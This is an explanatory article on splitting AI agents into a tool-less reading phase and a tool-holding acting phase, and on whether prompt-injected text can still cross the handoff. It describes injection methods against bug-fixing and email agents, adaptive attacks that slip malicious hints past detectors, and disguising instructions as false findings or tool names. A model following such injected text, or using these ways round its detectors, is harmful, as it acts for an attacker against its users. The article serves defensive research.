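# Can a compromised analysis phase mislead an AI agent's execution phase through its text alone?

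## How reading is separated from acting, and what still passes between them

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as a command line, an email account or a web browser. Many agents also read material written by strangers, such as web pages, incoming mail and product reviews. In a prompt injection, an attacker places text in this material that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. Some defences split the agent into two phases. The analysis phase reads the untrusted material and has no dangerous tools, while the execution phase has the tools and receives only what the analysis phase passes on. Security researchers disagree about whether an attacker who has taken over the analysis phase can still steer the execution phase using only the text that passes between them.

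### An agent that reads bug reports

An agent that fixes bugs in a public software project reads bug reports that anyone can file. It searches the code for the cause, edits the faulty lines and submits a patch, which is a file listing its changes. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) studied such an agent in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*. They used mini-swe-agent, an existing program in which a model issues one shell command, reads the output and decides on the next.

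The agent is vulnerable because the model receives the developer's prompt and the bug report as one continuous text, and nothing prevents the report from containing instructions of its own. Jacob and colleagues added a request to the end of each of 180 real bug reports, asking for an unrelated file in the project's top folder. The file was harmless, but it stood in for something worse, such as a backdoor. With GPT-5.2, the finished patch contained the file in 98.9% of cases. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test on 232 reports, where the injected instruction was either to write a secret code to a new file or to delete an existing file. The injection succeeded 97.0% of the time.

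These rates come from one model and one kind of task. In *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, Cheng and Tsao (2026) attacked a single-agent email assistant running on gpt-5-mini with 22,899 texts that had worked against older models in an earlier contest. Only 2.83% succeeded. A single agent does not always fail, but whether it does depends entirely on the model's judgement when it reads the text.

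### The same agent in two parts

The split version does the job in four steps.

1. The user asks the system to fix a given report. The execution phase gets this request and access to the code, without the text of the report.
2. The analysis phase reads the report and looks through the code for the likely cause. It has no tool that changes the project itself.
3. The analysis phase writes the handoff, which is everything it passes on. For a login fault, the handoff might give the file, the line numbers, the kind of bug and a sentence about the cause.
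4. The execution phase reads the handoff, opens those lines, edits them, runs the tests and submits the patch.

Papers use different names for the two phases, including reader and actor, quarantined and privileged agent, and explore and safe agent. What the first phase passes to the second varies more. Cheng and Tsao pass on a structured summary of each email, with fields for the sender, subject, gist and any action items. Hu and colleagues, working on bug reports, send a hint of at most 100 characters before a step. Jacob and colleagues' bug-fixing design passes on no prose, only file numbers, line numbers and categories from a fixed list.

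The handoff also has to be the only way for text to pass from the analysis phase to the execution phase. If both phases worked in one folder, a hijacked analysis phase could leave text in a file for the execution phase to read later. Jacob and colleagues prevent this by starting the execution phase on a clean copy of the code. In Hu and colleagues' design, the analysis phase proposes a command at each step, but the system never runs it.

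The split guarantees only that the analysis phase cannot call a tool it wasn't given. In Cheng and Tsao's email assistant, the model that reads the mail has a single tool, which stores a summary. The platform enforces that limit, so it holds however persuasive the injected text is.

The code-hosting service GitHub offers a division of this kind in its Agentic Workflows, which run AI agents as automated jobs on a software project. *Under the hood* (2026) explains that everything in such a job shares one trust domain by default, so a rogue agent could access authentication secrets and contact any server. In the split design, the agent's job has read-only permissions. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* documentation describes how the agent submits requests as structured output and separate jobs carry out the permitted ones. GitHub claims that even a fully compromised agent "cannot directly modify repository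 state". The agent can still cause changes indirectly in some configurations, which automatically publish content or merge code changes when it requests them.

Separating the phases does not make the handoff trustworthy. An analysis phase compromised by an injection writes the handoff under the attacker's influence, and the execution phase cannot check it against the original report. Cheng and Tsao tested this with the 649 email attacks that had succeeded against their single agent. The leak rate, the share of attacks whose injected content appeared in the handoff, was 63.7%. A leak gives the attacker an opportunity, but the execution phase did not send the unauthorised email in any of those runs.

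An analysis phase that passed nothing to the execution phase could not mislead it. When Hu and colleagues tried this with the bug-report agent, attack success fell to zero, but the share of bugs fixed also fell to zero, from 61.2% for the undivided agent. Jacob and colleagues explain that without the report, the execution phase has to guess at a plausible fault in a project that may have thousands of files. This kind of work therefore requires some information to pass between the phases.

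### Where the design comes from

The idea is older than language models. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, applied it to OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers. OpenSSH needed the machine's highest level of privilege throughout a connection, so a programming error could give a remote attacker control of the whole system. Provos and colleagues split the program into a privileged process, the monitor, and an unprivileged child process that handles all the network traffic. When the child needs something that requires privilege, it sends a request to the monitor. The monitor checks the request against a table of those allowed at that stage of the login, and shuts down if the request is invalid.

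After the change, about two thirds of the source code ran without privilege. Provos and colleagues reviewed known security holes in OpenSSH and concluded that the split would have contained them. One of these was in an outside compression library, so no audit of OpenSSH's own code could have caught it.

They also warned that the interface between the two processes is itself "a venue of attack" for someone who has taken over the child. They kept the list of valid requests short for that reason, and designed the requests so that the child never receives anything sensitive. For instance, it can ask for a digital signature but never gets the signing key.

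The comparison with AI agents weakens here because the OpenSSH monitor is ordinary code that looks up a request type in a table, whereas an execution phase is a language model. If the handoff contains prose, the model that reads it is open to the same kind of attack as the model that wrote it.

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes a design built around this difficulty. A privileged model takes the user's requests and can use tools. A quarantined model processes untrusted text and has no tools, and Willison assumes it could go rogue at any moment. The controller, which is ordinary software, passes data between them. Willison says the quarantined model's unfiltered output must never reach the privileged model, because a devious enough injection can make that output carry the attack onward, unchanged or modified.

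He allowed one exception for output that software can verify, such as when the quarantined model sorts a text into one of a fixed set of categories. The privileged model receives anything else as a named placeholder, which it can pass to a tool without reading the contents. Willison called his own solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text through to the privileged model would undo the protection.

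### Three ways to do harm through the handoff

Willison's rule mainly addresses the *carried instruction*, an attacker's instruction that reaches the execution phase inside the handoff, copied or reworded. Suppose a bug report asks for a new file unrelated to the bug, and the analysis phase writes in its summary that the repair requires this file. The execution phase has only the summary to rely on, so it creates the file.

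An attacker can also mislead the execution phase without instructions, by getting a *false finding* into the handoff. A false finding is an untrue or slanted statement, score or choice. Here the report leads the analysis phase to blame the bug on a password check that works correctly, and the handoff names those lines as the source. The execution phase then rewrites sound code and leaves the real bug alone, even though the handoff contains no unusual instructions. Jacob and colleagues concede that an attacker could mislead their execution phase in this way. They exclude such attacks from their definition of prompt injection, arguing that the agent is still pursuing the user's task, but that exclusion is open to dispute.

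The remaining kind of harm is a *tampered value* inside an action the user wanted. For example, the repair may need an additional software library, and the execution phase may take the library's name from the handoff. Adding a library is legitimate, but the handoff now names a malicious package. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case, in which a user asks an office assistant to send today's schedule to his boss. The assistant settles its plan before it opens the calendar, so text hidden in a calendar entry cannot add an action to the plan, but it can still change the body of the email.

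A tampered value can cause harm even if no model in the execution phase reads it. An opaque reference hides the text from the privileged model but delivers it unchanged to the tool. A defence that blocks every instruction carried in the text may therefore still let through a tampered library name.

Instructions and findings are harder to separate in practice than these examples suggest, because a bug-fixing agent's handoff is meant to tell the execution phase what to change. For example, a handoff might state that a security check is obsolete and locks out valid users. This is phrased as a finding, but to a model whose job is to repair faults, it works much like an order to remove the check.

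### A guiding principle, and five views of how to meet it

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, whose group includes researchers from ETH Zurich, IBM and Google, offer a principle that covers all of these cases. Once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with negative side effects on the system or its environment. At a minimum, the exposed agent must have no tool that can break the system's integrity or confidentiality. They add that its output should not pose later risks, such as manipulating an agent's future actions, so the principle also applies to the handoff.

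Willison (2025), in a blog post also titled *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, says that anyone who can get text in front of the exposed model should be treated as having complete control over its output.

Taken literally, the principle would rule out the bug-report agent, whose purpose is to let a stranger's report lead to a change in the code. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues largely accept this. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to give reliable guarantees with the current class of language models, and they recommend agents that can do less. Their safest design for a software engineering agent lets outside code and documentation through only as a strictly formatted description, for example with method names limited to 30 characters. They judge an injection unlikely to survive such formatting. Willison is not sure that even 30 characters are safe,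 since an attacker might write a method name that reads like a destructive command with a plausible justification.

The report has to influence the code for the agent to be useful, but researchers disagree about what form that influence should take and how to limit it. Cheng and Tsao hold that taking dangerous tools away from the analysis phase removes most of the danger, because that limit holds whatever the model does. They treat the structured summary, which strips injected text of its persuasive framing, as additional hardening. Hu and colleagues would let free text through if it is short and a detector screens it first. Jacob and colleagues consider only numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from a fixed list safe for the execution phase to read. Stricter proponents, drawing on Willison's placeholders and on plans that the agent fixes in advance, would keep the execution phase from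 reading anything untrusted. Others expect the execution phase to be wrong some of the time however the handoff is designed, and would limit what it can do with sandboxes and human approval of sensitive steps.

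## The view that separation leaves little to exploit

Cheng and Tsao are the most confident of these researchers that separation alone removes most of the danger. The attacker's words may still reach the execution phase in a summary, but Cheng and Tsao argue that they lose most of their persuasive force when another model rewrites them. They recommend this design as a baseline requirement for any production agent that handles untrusted input.

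### The reader and the actor

Cheng and Tsao built their email assistant on OpenClaw, an open-source platform for agents with many tools. Their analysis phase, the reader, can only store a summary of the emails. Their execution phase, the actor, has three tools, for fetching the waiting summary, sending email and storing a result.

*Prompt injection*, a page of OpenClaw's documentation, recommends a similar arrangement to limit the damage from a hijacked agent. But the operator has to set it up carefully. By default, any agent on the platform can message any other, so a reader agent without dangerous tools could still pass text to an agent that has them.

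The second part of Cheng and Tsao's defence is to have the reader hand off its summary in JSON, a text format with named fields that software can parse. The fields for the email body and action items contain free text, so the format alone doesn't keep instructions out. Instructions even belong in the action items field, because it records what the sender asks someone to do.

A small program, the validator, then searches each summary for three kinds of pattern: email addresses, fragments of tool-call syntax, and stock phrases from known injections. Cheng and Tsao ran it in audit mode, where it recorded matches but let every summary through, so none of their results depends on blocking. They suggest that a production system should reject or clean flagged summaries, though a rule against email addresses would also catch much ordinary mail.

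### The attacks and the four configurations

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes the public contest that supplied the attacks. The 839 participants wrote emails to a simulated assistant, trying to make it send a message the user had not requested. They made 461,640 submissions in two phases between December 2024 and April 2025.

The contest had four scenarios. In the first two, the user asked for a summary of two emails or of ten. In the third, the user asked a question and a search retrieved the ten most relevant emails. The fourth worked the same way, but the attacker also had to get a budget figure from another email into the outgoing message.

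Participants knew which defences they faced and received feedback on every attempt, which let them refine many of their attacks at length. But the defences all protected a single assistant that both read the mail and could use the email tool. Most were detectors that screened incoming text, and one marked the emails as data so that the model would not take them for instructions. No participant had to write an email that would still work after one model had summarised it for another.

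Cheng and Tsao started from 41,173 submissions that they describe as successes from the contest's first phase. Success here seems to mean only that the assistant called the email tool. Abdelnabi and colleagues count about 7,200 such calls among undetected attacks and 34,000 among detected ones, which add up to almost the same number. Only about 3,000 of the undetected attacks also got the recipient and the content right.

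After removing emails with identical bodies, Cheng and Tsao ran the remaining 22,899 attacks against their single gpt-5-mini agent. They then tried the 649 attacks that succeeded on three other versions of the assistant.

| Configuration | Successful attacks out of 649 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 649 | 100% |
| Single agent that writes JSON | 92 | 14.18% |
| Reader and actor, without JSON | 2 | 0.31% |
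| Reader and actor, with JSON | 0 | 0% |

The baseline is 100% because Cheng and Tsao kept only the attacks that had already worked. Language models do not respond the same way every time, so some of the 649 attacks would probably fail on a second attempt against the same agent. Cheng and Tsao do not report a second attempt, so chance may explain part of each improvement.

The single agent that writes JSON is a more reliable comparison, because Cheng and Tsao did not select the attacks for their success against it. Facing the same attacks with the same model, it failed 92 times, while the split without JSON failed twice. That gap is too large to be plausibly due to chance, and it is the study's best evidence that separation protects more than formatting does.

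The 649 attacks came from one particular set-up, and another might have sent a much larger and more varied set through to the split agent. When Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed contest attacks on GPT-5 mini, 47% succeeded, compared with 2.83% in Cheng and Tsao's test. The two teams may have selected different attacks, and Cheng and Tsao's agent ran inside OpenClaw with its own prompt.

### Does a summary disarm an attack?

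Cheng and Tsao measured the 63.7% leak rate with the full defence in place. The actor therefore read about 413 summaries with injected content, but it never sent the attacker's email. They explain that the leaked text arrives out of context, without the social engineering that made it effective.

Many contest emails relied on social pressure, such as an urgent appeal from a supposed colleague. A summary reduces that appeal to a plain statement that the sender wants someone to send a confirmation. The actor can read this as a fact about the email and has no particular reason to treat it as a request to itself.

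This is plausible, but Cheng and Tsao did not test it. They would have needed to give the actor the same leaked request with and without its original framing. A simpler explanation is also possible. The contest's users asked only for summaries and answers, so no task gave the actor a legitimate reason to send email, and an actor that never sent any would also have scored 0%.

Cheng and Tsao report no results for ordinary work, such as answering a message at the user's request. An assistant doing such work would have to carry out some action items, so it would need a way to tell the user's wishes from a stranger's.

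The leak rate is a rough measure because it appears to come from the validator's pattern matches. A summary that accurately reports an email's request to write to a certain address would match the pattern for addresses, even if the attack on the reader had failed. An instruction that is newly worded and contains no address might not match any pattern.

Summarising can also make an attack more credible. A good summary of an email removes the pressure along with the strange formatting and clumsy appeal that are signs of an attack. It may also blur who said what. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) examines this effect in agents that summarise what they have read and store it for later. In tests on AgentDojo, a standard collection of agent tasks with planted injections, it reports rates of 95.8% to 100% for outside text that ended up in memory as if it belonged to the user's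 own history, even where direct attacks rarely worked.

Dabirsiaghi (2026), in *Compaction Laundering*, found that five coding agents that summarise their own conversations similarly lost track of who had written what, but four that kept a separate record of each message's author did not. Cheng and Tsao's handoff resembles those four in one respect, because it has a field for the sender and the actor fetches it through a dedicated tool. That may have helped the actor distinguish the email's requests from the user's.

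Cheng and Tsao never tested the split versions on the 22,250 emails that failed against the single agent. When they restate their results as a share of all 22,899 attacks (0.009% for the split without JSON), they assume that all 22,250 would fail again. Some may have failed because gpt-5-mini recognised the raw email as suspicious. The actor never sees the raw email, so if the summary leaves out the warning signs, the actor would have to judge the request without them.

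### How much can zero out of 649 show?

Seeing no successes in 649 attempts is compatible, by the usual 95% standard, with a true success rate of up to roughly one attack in 220. If each attack had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of seeing no successes would be (1 − *p*)^649, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.46%. At that rate, an attacker who sent a thousand such emails could expect four or five to work.

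The upper limit on the success rate is looser for the attacks most relevant to the argument about framing. Only about 413 summaries contained injected content, and although none led to a successful attack, that result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.7%.

The two successes against the split without JSON are compatible with a true success rate between 0.04% and 1.1%, which overlaps with the range for the full defence. Two successes are too few to support Cheng and Tsao's statement that adding JSON "closes the gap to zero". If the two versions were equally secure, two successes would both be against the version without JSON a quarter of the time. The 323-fold improvement they report from isolation also rests on those two successes. Given the same uncertainty, it could be as low as 90-fold, assuming the 100% baseline is accurate.

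These calculations assume that the attacks are independent, which they probably are not. Contest teams repeatedly revised the same email, and removing identical bodies leaves the near-copies. Abdelnabi and colleagues sorted their 208,095 distinct attacks into 500 groups by wording, and the 20 largest groups held between 1,000 and 3,000 attacks each. They interpret this as diversity because no group dominates, but it also means that many attacks closely resemble one another. If the 649 attacks fell into 100 families whose members always succeed or fail together, zero successes would be compatible with a success rate of up to about 3%.

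More attempts with the same emails would narrow these ranges but wouldn't show how well the split works against emails written to defeat it. Cheng and Tsao acknowledge that they did not test attacks designed to survive a JSON summary and a handoff between agents.

### Does isolation rule out data theft?

Cheng and Tsao make their strongest claim about the fourth scenario, in which the attacker tries to steal the budget figure. They argue that theft requires content to cross the boundary between the agents, and that isolation blocks this "categorically". Of the 173 attacks in this scenario, 49 succeeded against the single agent that writes JSON, the highest rate of any scenario, and none succeeded against either version of the split.

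The design does not support the view that separation leaves little to exploit. The reader sees both the attacker's email and the email containing the figure, and an accurate summary of the second would include the figure. The actor, which can send email, then reads the summaries, so it can receive both the secret and the attacker's request. The platform blocks the reader from sending email, but relies on the actor's judgement alone to stop it from sending the figure.

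A categorical guarantee would have to hold even if the actor did exactly what the attacker wanted. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) formally models this worst case, in which an agent at each step either follows its plan or makes the attacker's call, and a separate monitor receives the calls. Cheng and Tsao's design has no such monitor between the actor and the email tool. Their evidence is zero thefts in 173 attempts, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.7%.

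### Similar pipelines in other tests

No one has yet published a replication of the OpenClaw experiment, but *AgentSys* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested a related design on different tasks. The main agent holds the user's request and never reads raw tool output. Before each tool call, it declares which fields it wants back, such as a name and an email address. A temporary worker agent reads the output and returns those fields as JSON, and the system then discards the worker and everything else it read.

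Wen and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, whose tasks cover banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack. With GPT-4o-mini and no defence, 30.66% of attacks succeeded. Isolation alone reduced this to 2.19%. The rate was 8.62% with only their other two defences, a model that checks the workers' tool calls and another that cleans suspicious text. All three together reduced it to 0.78%.

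As in Cheng and Tsao's results, isolation achieved more than the other measures did without it, but the improvement was much smaller, at about 14-fold. This is partly because Wen and colleagues' workers can call tools themselves, and some of the remaining attacks succeeded inside a worker without needing to mislead the main agent. Cheng and Tsao's reader prevents such attacks. The baselines also differ, because Wen and colleagues did not restrict their test to attacks that had already succeeded.

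Wen and colleagues also measured how many tasks the agent completed without attacks. The undefended agent completed 63.54%, the version with isolation alone 56.10%, and the full system 64.36%. Because the agent was still completing tasks, their low attack rates are more informative than an attack rate of zero for an actor that may never have had a reason to act.

*ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) compares four defences, including a two-model design, in systems of several agents. None worked against all the attacks tested. The comparison covered malicious users, compromised agents and colluding agents, so it provides little evidence about hostile email, but it is a reason not to treat separation as a general remedy.

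Unlike Cheng and Tsao, Wen and colleagues attacked the handoff itself. An injection meant to slip extra content into the worker's JSON raised the attack success rate from 0.78% to 1.43%. An automated method that revised its attacks after each failure reached 2.06% overall and 6.94% on the banking tasks. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that a text field can still carry an attacker's words and identify the returned fields as the main remaining target.

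## The view that text may cross if it is short and screened

Hu and colleagues expect some of an attacker's words to reach the execution phase, so they try to make those words harmless by keeping each message too short to persuade and having a detector check it first. When they tested their design with texts written to defeat it, a few succeeded.

Shortening and screening the text is a form of sanitisation, which means checking, rewriting, shortening or blocking the handoff before the execution phase reads it. *PISanitizer* (2025) defines the aim as removing injected text so that it no longer influences the model that reads the rest. That definition covers instructions carried in the handoff, but a sanitiser could fully meet it and still let a false finding through.

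### How each form of screening works and fails

Researchers built most sanitisers for a single agent, to screen what its tools return, but the same methods can screen a handoff.

Pattern rules need the least computation, because ordinary software applies them without calling a model. The sanitiser in *SPILLWAY* (2026) deletes text that imitates the markers chat systems use to show who is speaking. It also replaces passages that address the agent about its task or spell out a tool call. One rule removes claims that a payee's bank account has changed, along with the new account. This rule is unusual in targeting a false finding, but it works only because the designers foresaw that particular fraud.

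Another *SPILLWAY* rule looks for the template that a test benchmark uses for its injections. Such a rule will score well on that benchmark even if it would not stop an attacker who writes differently. Cheng and Tsao's validator, which uses a list of stock phrases, has the same weakness. However, *SPILLWAY* relies on a separate layer to block harmful actions, and uses the sanitiser mainly to keep the agent working on the user's task.

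A detector is a model that judges whether a text contains an injection. Some detectors are small classifiers, such as the two open-source ones that *CausalArmor* (2026) used for comparison. *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) describes another kind, known-answer detection, which asks a model to repeat a given word while ignoring the suspect text. If the word is missing from the answer, the model has probably followed the suspect text instead. But this test might miss an attack that takes effect only in a particular situation, such as halfway through a bug repair.

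Detectors can also miss an injection because they scan only part of the text. The defence in *LivePI* (2026) samples several regions of a long tool result, including the beginning, middle and end, so an injection between the samples could escape it. A short handoff avoids this problem because the detector can scan all of it.

Some sanitisers have a second model rewrite the text, and what that model keeps depends on its instructions. *CausalArmor* tells the model to remove all instructions and keep only facts relevant to the user's request. This could remove too much, because a bug report's steps for reproducing the fault are also instructions. The firewall in *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) removes only injections that ask for something unrelated to the user's task. An attacker can get around it by presenting the unwanted action as part of the task, as in the earlier example of a report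 claiming that the repair requires a new file.

*Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) has a model delete the words that would trigger a particular tool call. This ties the cleaning to a concrete action, but it doesn't address text that misleads the agent about a call it would have made anyway. Any rewriting model also has to read the attacker's text, so the attacker can try to hijack that model.

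Software enforces a length limit by counting characters, not by judging meaning, so persuasive wording cannot defeat it. But the limit also restricts useful information, and harmful content can be very short. For example, the name of a malicious software library might take 20 characters.

A developer can also tell the execution phase that the handoff is untrusted and should be treated as background information. The execution phase still has to decide which parts to rely on, and a bug-fixing agent can't ignore the handoff.

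### Deleting text or judging it

*WebMCP-Phalanx* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compares several defences against the same attacks. It examines WebMCP, a draft standard that lets a web page offer tools, such as a checkout function, to an AI agent. Each tool has a name and a description, and returns content when the agent calls it. Advertisers' scripts run on the page with the same rights as the site's own code, so a malicious script can offer its own tool.

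Lee and colleagues put injections in a tool's description or in the content the tool returned. They counted an attack as successful if the agent called the malicious tool and the attacker received the data.

| Defence | Successful attacks through the description | Successful attacks through returned content |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69 of 80 | 42 of 80 |
| Labels showing whether a tool is trusted | 71 of 80 | 38 of 80 |
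| Rules that delete the text unread | 25 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
| A quarantined model that judges the text | 0 of 80 | 2 of 80 |

The labels made almost no difference, because a malicious script on the same page could register a tool as validly as the site itself. Deleting the descriptions helped, but the agent still often called the tool because its name suited the task. Lee and colleagues then varied the name while keeping the injection the same. With the deletion rules in place, no attacks succeeded when the name was irrelevant or generic, but 70% did when it sounded like an essential step. A few well-chosen words were enough to steer the agent, which suggests that defences that rely on short messages may fail.

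The quarantined model did better because it read the descriptions and blocked the malicious ones, whatever the name. None of the 80 attacks on it succeeded, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3.7%. Lee and colleagues say most of the attacks that got through in returned content succeeded because the agent called the malicious tool before the check could run. Their account is not quite consistent, since they count four such runs across the two defences and then explain five.

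With this defence, the agent completed 56 of 80 tasks under attack and 61 of 80 without an attack. Lee and colleagues find no statistically significant difference, but with 80 runs per condition, the true loss could still be about 20 percentage points.

Lee and colleagues also tested the defence against an attacker who knew the quarantined model's prompt and could see whether each attempt succeeded. This attacker got 15 of 16 injected descriptions past the defence, typically after one rewrite, by moving the instruction into the tool's name. They recommend that the agent make no calls until the system has checked everything the agent can see, including names.

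Injected text can also affect an agent after its source is removed. In another test, a tool on one page returned instructions about a bank transfer, and the system removed the tool when the agent moved to a new page. The attack success rate fell only from 80% to 70%, because the text was still in the agent's conversation history. The rate fell to zero when the system also marked the leftover text as no longer valid.

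### A hint that supplies only what is missing

Hu and colleagues' design, Twin Agent, closes some of these gaps by limiting the untrusted text that the execution phase receives to one short hint per step. Cheng and Tsao's reader has to summarise an email without knowing what the actor will need, whereas Twin Agent's analysis phase sees the execution phase's whole history, including its commands and their results. The analysis phase works out what it would do next in the same position. If the execution phase lacks a detail from the bug report that it needs to do the same, the analysis phase sends that detail. Otherwise, it sends nothing.

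The idea comes from residual coding, a compression technique. Compressed video, for example, can store the difference between a frame and a prediction of it, which takes less space than the frame. Similarly, the two phases already share most of their information, so a hint needs to contain only the difference.

Hu and colleagues express the aim as an optimisation problem. The analysis phase should choose the hint *H* that will

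minimise *D*( πₛ(*T*, *H*, *I*), π(*T*, *U*, *I*) ), subject to length(*H*) ≤ *b*

Here *T* is the trusted material, such as the user's request, *U* is the untrusted material, and *I* is the execution phase's history so far. πₛ(*T*, *H*, *I*) is the action the execution phase takes after reading the hint, and π(*T*, *U*, *I*) is the action an undefended agent would take after reading the untrusted material itself. *D* measures how much the two actions differ, and *b* is the budget in characters. Within this budget, the hint should make the execution phase act as much as possible like an agent that has read everything. Hu and colleagues describe this task in a prompt and rely on the analysis phase to write a suitable hint, rather than solving the problem mathematically.

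When a bug report contains an injection, the undefended agent usually obeys it, so the formula has the hint imitate the action the attacker wants. A hint that met the objective perfectly would then carry the attack across. Hu and colleagues mean the hint to imitate helpful behaviour, but the formula doesn't distinguish that from hijacked behaviour, so the security has to come from the budget and the other protections.

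Hints were limited to 100 characters in two of the three benchmarks and 200 in the third, AgentDojo. The system cuts off or blocks longer hints. A detector, a model with a short prompt, blocks hints that look likely to cause changes unrelated to the bug. The execution phase's prompt includes a warning that hints are untrusted and an instruction to make only minimal repairs that the evidence in the code supports.

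The character limit applies to each hint separately, so an execution phase that took 30 steps could receive up to 3,000 characters in total, and earlier hints would remain in its history. Because the detector checks hints one at a time, an attacker might be able to spread a longer argument across several of them.

### Results against standard attacks

Hu and colleagues tested Twin Agent on the 232 bug reports, on AgentDojo, and on 60 tasks from DecodingTrust-Agent, a benchmark that includes customer-management and financial work. They compared it with an undefended agent and, in two cases, with another split design.

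| Benchmark and model | Agent | Tasks completed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug reports, GPT-5.2 | Undefended | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| | Split, no handoff | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | Twin Agent | 62.5% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Undefended | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| | CaMeL | 30.9% | 0.0% |
| | Twin Agent | 62.9% | 0.1% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent, GPT-5.2 | Undefended | 95.0% | 10.0% |
| | Twin Agent | 95.0% | 3.3% |
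| DecodingTrust-Agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Undefended | 96.7% | 26.7% |
| | Twin Agent | 93.3% | 3.3% |

The bug reports are the strongest case for the design. The execution phase fixed nothing without information from the report, but it matched the undefended agent when given hints of at most 100 characters, so the useful part of a bug report can evidently be very short.

On AgentDojo, the completion rate for Slack tasks fell from 90.5% to 66.7%, which is five fewer of the 21 tasks. The overall rate does not show this fall because the agent completed six more tasks across the other three groups. Hu and colleagues do not explain the fall. One possible reason is that some Slack tasks require the agent to pass on what it has read, which may take more than 200 characters.

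The comparison is somewhat unfair to CaMeL, a system that plans the task before reading anything untrusted. Hu and colleagues cut its permitted attempts from ten to three to save computing costs. They say this lowered its completion rate from the roughly 35% in the original paper to 30.9%. Even with ten attempts, CaMeL would still have been far behind Twin Agent's 62.9%.

The DecodingTrust-Agent results are less certain because there were only 60 tasks. With GPT-5.2, successful attacks fell from six to two, which could easily be chance. The fall from 16 to two with Gemini 3.5 Flash is much harder to explain as chance.

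### An attack designed for the hint channel

These results came from attacks that used fixed texts not tailored to the split. Hu and colleagues therefore built an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence, against the bug-fixing agent.

1. They used a model to write malicious hints for the execution phase. It knew the length limit and the detector's prompt, saw how the execution phase responded, and could revise each hint over 100 rounds. Ten searches for each of two goals, writing a code to a file and deleting a file, produced 20 hints. None made the execution phase take the malicious action in its very next step.
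2. They added text to the bug report telling the analysis phase to copy one of these hints word for word. It did so in 100% of trials.
3. They combined the two parts, giving each of the 232 reports a randomly chosen hint, and let the agent work through the whole task.

The second step confirms that the analysis phase offers no protection once an attacker has hijacked it. Any resistance has to come from the detector and the execution phase. In the full tasks, malicious hints passed the detector at least once in 57 of the 232 cases, and the execution phase carried out the malicious action in 11 of those 57. The attack success rate is the product of the two shares:

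57/232 × 11/57 = 11/232, or 24.6% × 19.3% ≈ 4.7%

The detector therefore stopped about three quarters of the attacks. When a hint got through, the execution phase followed it almost one time in five, though Hu and colleagues call its failure rate low. There were only 57 such cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 32%. If an attacker found a hint that always passed the detector, the overall attack success rate could approach that range.

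Choosing the hints at random may also understate the danger. Hu and colleagues do not report how many of the 20 hints produced the 11 successes. If two or three hints produced most of them, an attacker who knew which ones worked could use only those and succeed much more often.

One failure they describe shows why the single-step test found nothing. The hint reported a nonexistent fault whose obvious repair was the attacker's change, and it contained no command. The execution phase sensibly looked at the file and searched the project for a rule that would confirm the fault, but then made the change anyway. A test that stopped after one action could not have detected this. The example also shows how hard it is to distinguish a carried instruction from a false finding, since the attack worked by misdescribing the bug.

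### What the rerun shows

Hu and colleagues reran the 11 failed cases five times each, and none of the 55 runs ended in the malicious action. They conclude that the original failures were random. The rerun is good evidence that these 11 reports do not reliably defeat the defence. It is weaker evidence about the size of the risk, because zero out of 55 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5.3%, slightly above the 4.7% they first measured. If every run had a 4.7% chance of failing, 55 runs would produce no failures about 7% of the time.

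The result is harder to reconcile with the 11 failures in 57. If the hints had passed the detector again and the execution phase had followed them at the same rate, ten or eleven of the 55 reruns should have failed. Perhaps the detector blocked most of the hints the second time. Hu and colleagues do not report how many passed, so it is unclear whether the randomness comes mainly from the detector or the execution phase.

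A random failure is still useful to an attacker who can file more reports. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which a single strong attack on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time. The rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. The test used a different task and lacked Twin Agent's protections, so the growth might differ, but a low rate per attempt is only limited reassurance when an attacker can easily try again.

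Hu and colleagues suggest running the agent several times and taking a vote. If each run independently had a 4.7% chance of failing, at least two of three runs would fail about 0.6% of the time. Voting would help much less against a hint that misled every run in the same way.

They did not test attacks spread over several hints, because of the cost. They also did not run adaptive attacks on the other two benchmarks. AgentDojo's larger budget gives an attacker twice as much room.

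### How much room a hint needs

Hu and colleagues varied the length limit from 50 to 200 characters and also tried removing it. Longer hints let the agent fix more bugs but also made attacks on the execution phase more successful. This supports their claim that developers can trade usefulness against security by adjusting this one limit.

The test is too small to identify the best number. The completion rates come from 20 bugs, so one bug changes the rate by five percentage points. The attack rates come from ten searches for malicious hints at each setting, so one successful search changes the rate by ten points.

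A separate comparison found that the warning and the detector each reduced successful attacks, and using both worked best. Twin Agent also costs more to run, because two models have to process every step. At budgets of 50 and 100 characters, it cost about twice as much per bug as the undefended agent.

Hu and colleagues argue that useful information usually takes little space, while persuading a strong model to change its behaviour takes a lot, so the ideal length limit lies between the two. But for a false finding there may be no such gap, because pointing to the wrong file takes no more characters than pointing to the right one. Any limit that allows a useful hint would then also allow a misleading one.

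### Do strong models resist short injections?

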